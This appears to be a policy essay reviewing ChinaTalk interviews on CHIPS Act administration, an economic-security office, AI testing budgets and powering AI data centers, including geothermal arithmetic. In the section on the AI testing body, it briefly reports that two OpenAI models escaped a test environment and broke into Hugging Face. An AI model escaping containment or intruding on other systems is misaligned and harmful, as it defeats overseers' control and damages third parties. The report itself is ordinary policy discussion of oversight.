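Fisher thinks an industry should pass three tests before the government subsidizes it. The country must badly need the product, a rival must be able to cut off the supply, and public money must be able to change the economics permanently. He argues that leading-edge chips pass the third test because fabs are highly automated. Building one costs much more in America than in Asia, but running it does not, so a subsidy for construction can be enough.

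Schneider asked whether Congress should have given the executive branch the same money for economic security in general, but soon dropped the idea because Congress would never give $100 billion for so vague a purpose. He instead divided industries into two groups, an idea he credited to Schmidt. Industries such as chips need so much money that Congress has to choose them and fund them directly. A standing office with its own modest fund, and perhaps the power to borrow, would handle much smaller chokepoints such as rare earths. Fisher puts the entire rare earth market at $5 billion to $6 billion a year, small enough for the government to subsidize indefinitely if it had to.

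Such an office would need people who understand particular industries, and the government has had few of them. Schneider has repeated a former official's remark that only two people in government were following the commercial chip industry in 2015. He suggested bringing industry analysts into government for limited terms, as the US Digital Service does with software engineers. Schmidt thought the idea was a natural fit but saw no need for the jobs to be temporary. Fisher liked the limited terms because most of his own recruits came from private companies and wanted to return. But he doubted that a permanent office could keep attracting such people, and feared it would be no better than good.

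The CHIPS Program Office had advantages that would be hard to repeat. It had $780 million for running costs, authority to pay some staff above normal government rates, and a commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, who called candidates herself. It grew to 180 people and took about 67 days to hire someone, compared with about 100 across the government. A report by the Commerce Department's inspector general found that the office had exceeded its hiring goals but criticized it for not having a comprehensive workforce plan. Early in 2025, the Trump administration laid off 40 or 50 of the staff.

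Schneider's other proposal is to map the ways China could put economic pressure on the United States. For each threat over the next five to ten years, analysts would estimate the damage to output and jobs and list the available remedies and their costs. Congress or the president could then choose from options that had not been written by mining or chemical companies. Schneider asked whether analysis alone would attract the best people, and both guests said it would not. Schmidt said the Commerce Department already had capable analysts, but that talented people come when there is money to spend on solutions. Schneider took this as an argument for attaching a small investment fund to the office.

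Schneider would limit the fund to existing chokepoints. He is confident that an independent office with $50 billion could fix most of them, because the technology to do so already exists. He does not trust the government to pick the next great industry and would rather see its science agencies do their jobs well. Fisher would go further, arguing that China gained its hold over batteries by backing electric cars early and that the United States should try the same with technologies such as advanced packaging.

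Bruce Andrews proposed a much larger reorganization in ChinaTalk's *Chips Act Lore + a Department of Competitiveness*. Andrews was deputy commerce secretary under President Obama and later ran government affairs at Intel, which stood to gain more from the CHIPS Act than any other company. He would turn the Commerce Department into a Department of Competitiveness with divisions for economic development, technology and trade. It would absorb small-business programs, rural broadband, the government's separate statistics bureaus and possibly the US Trade Representative. Schneider drew out the details and called the exercise "fan fiction," but he didn't adopt the plan. Schneider's proposed office would add money and expertise that the government lacks, while Andrews would mainly rearrange existing agencies. Andrews said the main obstacle was Congress, where eight committees and 79 subcommittees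 oversaw his department. Congress refused to let Obama consolidate agencies because members did not want to lose their jurisdictions.

### Self-dealing and trust

Schneider's main worry about his own proposal is corruption. Relatives of presidents and cabinet members now sit on the boards of companies that receive government money, he said, and this could "poison the well" for any fund that gives officials discretion. If voters come to see such funds as a way to reward friends, they may refuse to support even one that is run honestly.

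Fisher answered that good design can keep politics out. Neither he nor Schmidt was a political appointee, and many of the people he hired were Republicans. He suggested a more independent body with built-in transparency, and warned that abandoning these funds would leave dangers unaddressed. Schmidt was more cautious and would use tax credits and other simple tools by default, letting officials choose recipients only where the case is unusually strong, as with chips or the emergency in rare earths. He also hoped that the officials now working on critical minerals would become a lasting group of experts.

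Schmidt's answer is safer because, by his own account, the protections Fisher praised were habits of the office and not law. Companies had seen this weakness during the negotiations, when they asked who would be running the office in ten years, and Intel ran into it within a year. Schneider's support for the Intel deal is also hard to reconcile with his worry about trust, since he backed it as a way to give Trump a reason to care about one company.

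### The AI testing body

Schneider makes the same complaint about thin staffing and funding in AI safety. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced AI models for the government. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. Schneider told the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that someone has to establish whether such models are safe. He said OpenAI had failed to prevent this incident despite having every financial reason to avoid such failures. He doubted that CAISI could assess the models' safety on about $10 million a year, or that its British counterpart could on about $50 million.

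These figures were offhand. The one for CAISI matches what Congress set aside in 2024 for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, but Schneider cited no current budget. He also had no design for a better body. He expects any independent tester to be too strict, because the public will blame it for a disaster but not for the benefits lost to delay. Still, the comparison with the chip program supports his complaint about CAISI's size. The CHIPS Program Office expected its $780 million for running costs to last 20 to 30 years, an average of $26 million to $39 million a year. By Schneider's figure, CAISI has less than half of that.

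## Powering AI data centers in the United States

A chip adds to a country's compute only if there is electricity to run it. Schneider discussed this problem on ChinaTalk in early 2025 with three people who had worked on it. As a National Security Council official, Ben Della Rocca had helped write President Biden's January 2025 executive order on AI infrastructure. Tim Fist and Arnab Datta, colleagues at the Institute for Progress, had just published proposals that went further than the order. According to the interview's introduction, new power capacity is the key technological barrier to building data centers over the next five years. Nearly all the policy detail comes from the guests, while Schneider was enthusiastic about one technology, raised a doubt about it and gave two warnings.

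Della Rocca said the need for power was growing fast because the compute used to train leading models was rising four- or fivefold a year. Even with more efficient chips, a single training run would soon need gigawatts, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Running the finished models takes additional electricity, at many smaller sites.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, now projects that the world's data centers will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). They used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The November report also counts 93 large AI sites that would together need about 50 gigawatts (Morales, *AI data center power demand will double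 by 2030*, 2026).

### Why a new data center waits for power

A developer first needs permission to build, which on private land usually means satisfying state and local land-use rules. Building on federal land avoids many of these rules but triggers the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Opponents can sue over the study, and a judge can stop work while the case continues.

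The utility must then connect the site to the grid. If the existing lines cannot carry enough power, the site needs new ones, which Fist said take ten years on average to build, mostly because of permits. By his figures, the country was building about 500 miles of new transmission lines a year by 2025, down from 4,000 a decade earlier.

Equipment is scarce too. Della Rocca said buyers were waiting two and a half to three years for transformers, which lower the voltage of transmission lines to a level buildings can use. Datta said GE Vernova, a large manufacturer of gas turbines, might have none left to sell until after 2030. Fist said companies could bring gas plants online within a couple of years, which is only true for those that already have a turbine on order.

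Some companies hope to avoid the grid by building a power plant beside the data center. Datta called this extremely expensive and risky, and Della Rocca doubted that developers would find many places with three to five gigawatts available on site. Gas plants also cannot easily match sudden swings in an AI data center's demand, so these sites increasingly need batteries, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

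These shortages have since grown worse. The IEA found that turbines and transformers became harder to get over the past year, according to w.media's *Data center power demand will double by 2030*. But the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) also lists memory and advanced chip packaging as bottlenecks, so electricity is no longer clearly the main one.

### The guests' remedies

The January 2025 order offered developers sites owned by the Defense and Energy departments. It also told the Energy Department to share information about unbuilt power projects that already had permission to connect to the grid, so that a data center could buy from one of them instead of starting again. In return, developers had to use clean energy and meet security requirements. Della Rocca wanted the department to use its existing legal powers to work with private companies on building short transmission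 lines, dozens of miles long. This might bypass slow state approvals in some cases.

Fist saw two problems with the clean-energy rule and federal sites. The rule allowed natural gas only with carbon capture, which nobody could install in time, and building on federal land triggered NEPA review. He and Datta proposed using the Defense Production Act, which gives the president broad power over industry when national defense requires it. The president could order manufacturers to fill data centers' turbine and transformer contracts first, pay to expand supply, and speed up some permits. Fist argued that AI qualifies because the military will rely on models that private companies train.

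A priority order changes who gets the next turbine but doesn't increase the supply, so a utility that serves households might wait longer. Schneider, who worried about self-dealing, asked how far a president could go in giving all the turbines to a close ally who was building AI. Datta replied that the act was due for renewal and that Congress could add safeguards then.

Their third remedy was public money for the first plants of a new kind. Technology companies usually sign power purchase agreements, promising to buy electricity once a plant produces it, so someone else bears the loss if permits take too long or drilling fails. Banks consider that risk too high, and only a handful of venture capital firms will take it. Datta wanted the government either to provide capital or to reduce the uncertainty, so that technology companies would invest their own money at the start.

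### What replaced the order

Biden's order survived Trump's first revocations, as the law firm Wiley noted in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administrations AI EO*. Schneider told his guests that its renewable-energy rules would "obviously disappear in the next few weeks," but the whole order lasted until July 23, 2025, when Trump's *Executive Order 14318* (2025) revoked it. The White House gave the order's diversity and climate requirements as the reason in *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025).

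The new order still calls for using federal sites but drops the clean-energy condition. It covers data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, and the factories and power equipment they depend on. Agencies are to exempt more projects from full environmental review and to presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger NEPA. The Commerce Department is to offer loans, grants and other support, similar to what Datta wanted, but the order sets no amount.

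It does not mention the Defense Production Act. It also leaves out Fist's bargain of government help in exchange for better security.

### Geothermal

ChinaTalk's summary of the interview describes Schneider as "all-in on GEOTHERMAL." Conventional geothermal plants need a site with heat, water and porous or cracked rock, while next-generation plants need only the heat. A company drills into hot rock, fractures it to make a reservoir, pumps fluid through the cracks, and uses the heat the fluid brings up to drive a turbine. Schneider compared this to a steam boiler powered by the Earth and called it incredible.

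His guests gave him practical reasons to like it. The plants run day and night, and the best sites in the West overlap with federal land. Datta said 61% of oil and gas workers already had the right skills. He then worked out how much drilling it would take to supply 5 gigawatts by 2030, given that a set of three wells produces about 10 megawatts:

5,000 megawatts ÷ 10 megawatts per set = 500 sets

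500 sets × 3 wells = 1,500 wells

"This is child's play," Schneider said. Datta added that American companies had several times drilled 1,500 new shale wells in a single year. The arithmetic is right but covers only drilling. A company must also show that the rock yields enough heat, build the power plant and connect it. Datta also said the industry would first have to perfect the technology.

Schneider challenged what he called the "hype train," asking whether the industry could go from "some cute demonstration projects" to the necessary scale in three years. His doubt was reasonable, since by Datta's account shale gas needed decades of shared drilling costs, tax credits, easier permits and finally cheap loans. Fist answered that the country should build gas, solar and batteries at the same time, and Della Rocca expected next-generation geothermal to matter mainly after 2028.

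Fervo Energy's Cape Station in Utah is the best test so far. Its first unit began commercial operation on September 30, 2026, after 23 months of construction. The table compares the company's schedule with the guests' goal and uses their ratio to estimate the number of wells.

| Stage | Total capacity | Share of 5 gigawatts | Wells at three per 10 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit, operating | 33 megawatts | 0.7% | about 10 |
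| Three units, due by January 1, 2027 | about 100 megawatts | 2% | about 30 |
| Second phase, due in 2028 | about 500 megawatts | 10% | about 150 |
| The guests' goal for 2030 | 5,000 megawatts | 100% | 1,500 |

Schneider's doubt has held up better than his quip. Even if Fervo meets its schedule, the industry would need 4.5 gigawatts from other projects by 2030. Fervo has binding contracts for more than a gigawatt, so a lack of customers is not the obstacle. It also went public in May 2026, so at least the leading company can raise private capital.

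Cost is the harder question, and Barnard (2026), in *Fervo Has Reached Commercial Scale. What Has It Established?*, writes that nobody has yet demonstrated a competitive cost over a plant's lifetime. Cape Station generated 726 megawatt-hours in September, equal to about 22 hours at full output. That is unsurprising for a unit that started on the 24th, but it does not show how quickly the rock will cool. Canary Media's *In global first, a next-gen geothermal plant goes live* also cites high costs as a barrier to expansion, and Patel (2026), in *Fervo's Cape Station Starts Commercial Operations, Marking Major Enhanced Geothermal Milestone*, adds technical and operational problems.

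Even complete success would not be enough on its own. Five gigawatts of capacity running all year would produce about 44 terawatt-hours, less than a tenth of the growth in data center electricity demand that the IEA projects worldwide by 2030.

### Lawsuits and sabotage

The Trump administration had rescinded the government-wide NEPA regulations shortly before the interview. Schneider called the move "legally questionable" and said it exposed companies like Google and Amazon to lawsuits they would not have faced under Biden's approach. Datta pointed out that each agency's own NEPA rules were still in force. Della Rocca added that the statute itself had not changed and courts might judge new reviews by the standards of past ones.

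Earlier in the conversation, Schneider was much less worried. He said that by the time anyone sued under a later administration, the country would have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can, and the data centers would be running. He thought no president would switch them off at that point. He may be right about finished data centers, but Della Rocca was worried about an injunction before construction starts, when a delay costs a developer the most. The July order's new exemptions give opponents something to challenge at that stage.

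Schneider also warned that China might sabotage American data centers. He had been reading an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in which the United States pulls ahead and accelerates toward AGI. In that scenario, Schneider said, Beijing's incentive to leave the data centers alone "falls to basically zero." He argued that China benefits from OpenAI and Anthropic making new models as long as it can steal them. If it can't, he feared sabotage like the Stuxnet computer worm, which wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program. He mentioned drone attacks and a leak of cooling water that ruins the servers.

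Schneider's reasoning creates a problem for Fist's security plan, because China would have less reason to refrain from sabotaging the labs if it could no longer steal from them as easily. Fist still thought theft was worth delaying, and he also wanted spending on defense against sabotage. The situation Schneider described has not occurred, since the best Chinese models are only months behind. Schneider also did not consider whether fear of American retaliation would restrain Beijing.

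An attacker might be able to disrupt a data center by attacking the grid that powers it. Brookings' *Interwoven frontiers* describes "kill switch" capabilities that American officials say China planted in US infrastructure, though Beijing denies doing so. The paper also warns that modernizing the grid adds digital equipment that hackers could disable.

### China's surplus electricity

Some analysts think the United States is already losing to China on electricity supply. Roytburg (2025), in *AI experts return from China stunned*, quotes Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, who toured China's AI centers and found that people there regarded energy as a "solved problem." David Fishman, who studies China's electricity system, said the country's spare capacity had never fallen below 80% to 100% of what it needed, compared with about 15% on a typical American grid. China can also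 use idle coal plants if AI demand exceeds new renewable supply. Fishman's figure may overstate China's spare capacity if it counts solar and wind farms at full output, but the difference is still very large.

Schneider did not discuss this surplus in the interview, but his compute argument implies that electricity cannot replace missing chips. Cheap power lets China use less efficient chips, but it does not help Huawei make more of them. If the rest of the world has six times China's compute, five-sixths of its chips would have to sit idle before China had as much compute in use. At Schneider's ratio of about 10 to 1, the share would be nine-tenths.

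A smaller shortfall would still hurt, because the ratio includes chips that may not have power. American companies could put some of them in countries with spare power, and the United Arab Emirates is eager to host them. Brookings thinks companies are unlikely to move much of their training abroad in the near term, partly for legal reasons. Fishman's argument also gets stronger with time, because Schneider's chip forecast covers about five years, and if China's chip shortage eases after that, the country will still have its power stations.

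### Residents and ratepayers

Many Americans object to data centers for reasons unrelated to China. Roytburg reports that data centers added at least $15 a month to a typical household's electricity bill in Ohio in the summer of 2025. In Texas, the candidate who won the 2026 governor's race had promised a data center freeze, according to a Fortune headline. Emissions are another concern. Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* that the IEA expects carbon dioxide from data centers to rise 70% by 2030.

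Schneider did not answer the objections about bills or local opposition in the interview. He came closest when he asked whether "hanging lots of transmission lines over people's farms or whatever" really mattered for data centers. His guests answered only that the lines were necessary. On climate, he asked whether Google, Amazon and Microsoft would abandon their promises to reach net-zero emissions by 2030. Datta said the promises were real but probably wouldn't stop a company from opening a coal plant if that got it to AGI first.

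The guests' plans could make local opposition worse. Della Rocca wanted the Energy Department to have a larger role in deciding who pays for new power lines, which state utility commissions usually decide. Those commissions are slow, but households can argue before them that a technology company should pay for the lines it needs.

Requiring developers to supply their own power would address some of this. Semafor cites an analysis by the bank ING suggesting that the generators and batteries that developers are now building could support local grids. But a company that builds its own gas plant still competes with the local utility for turbines.
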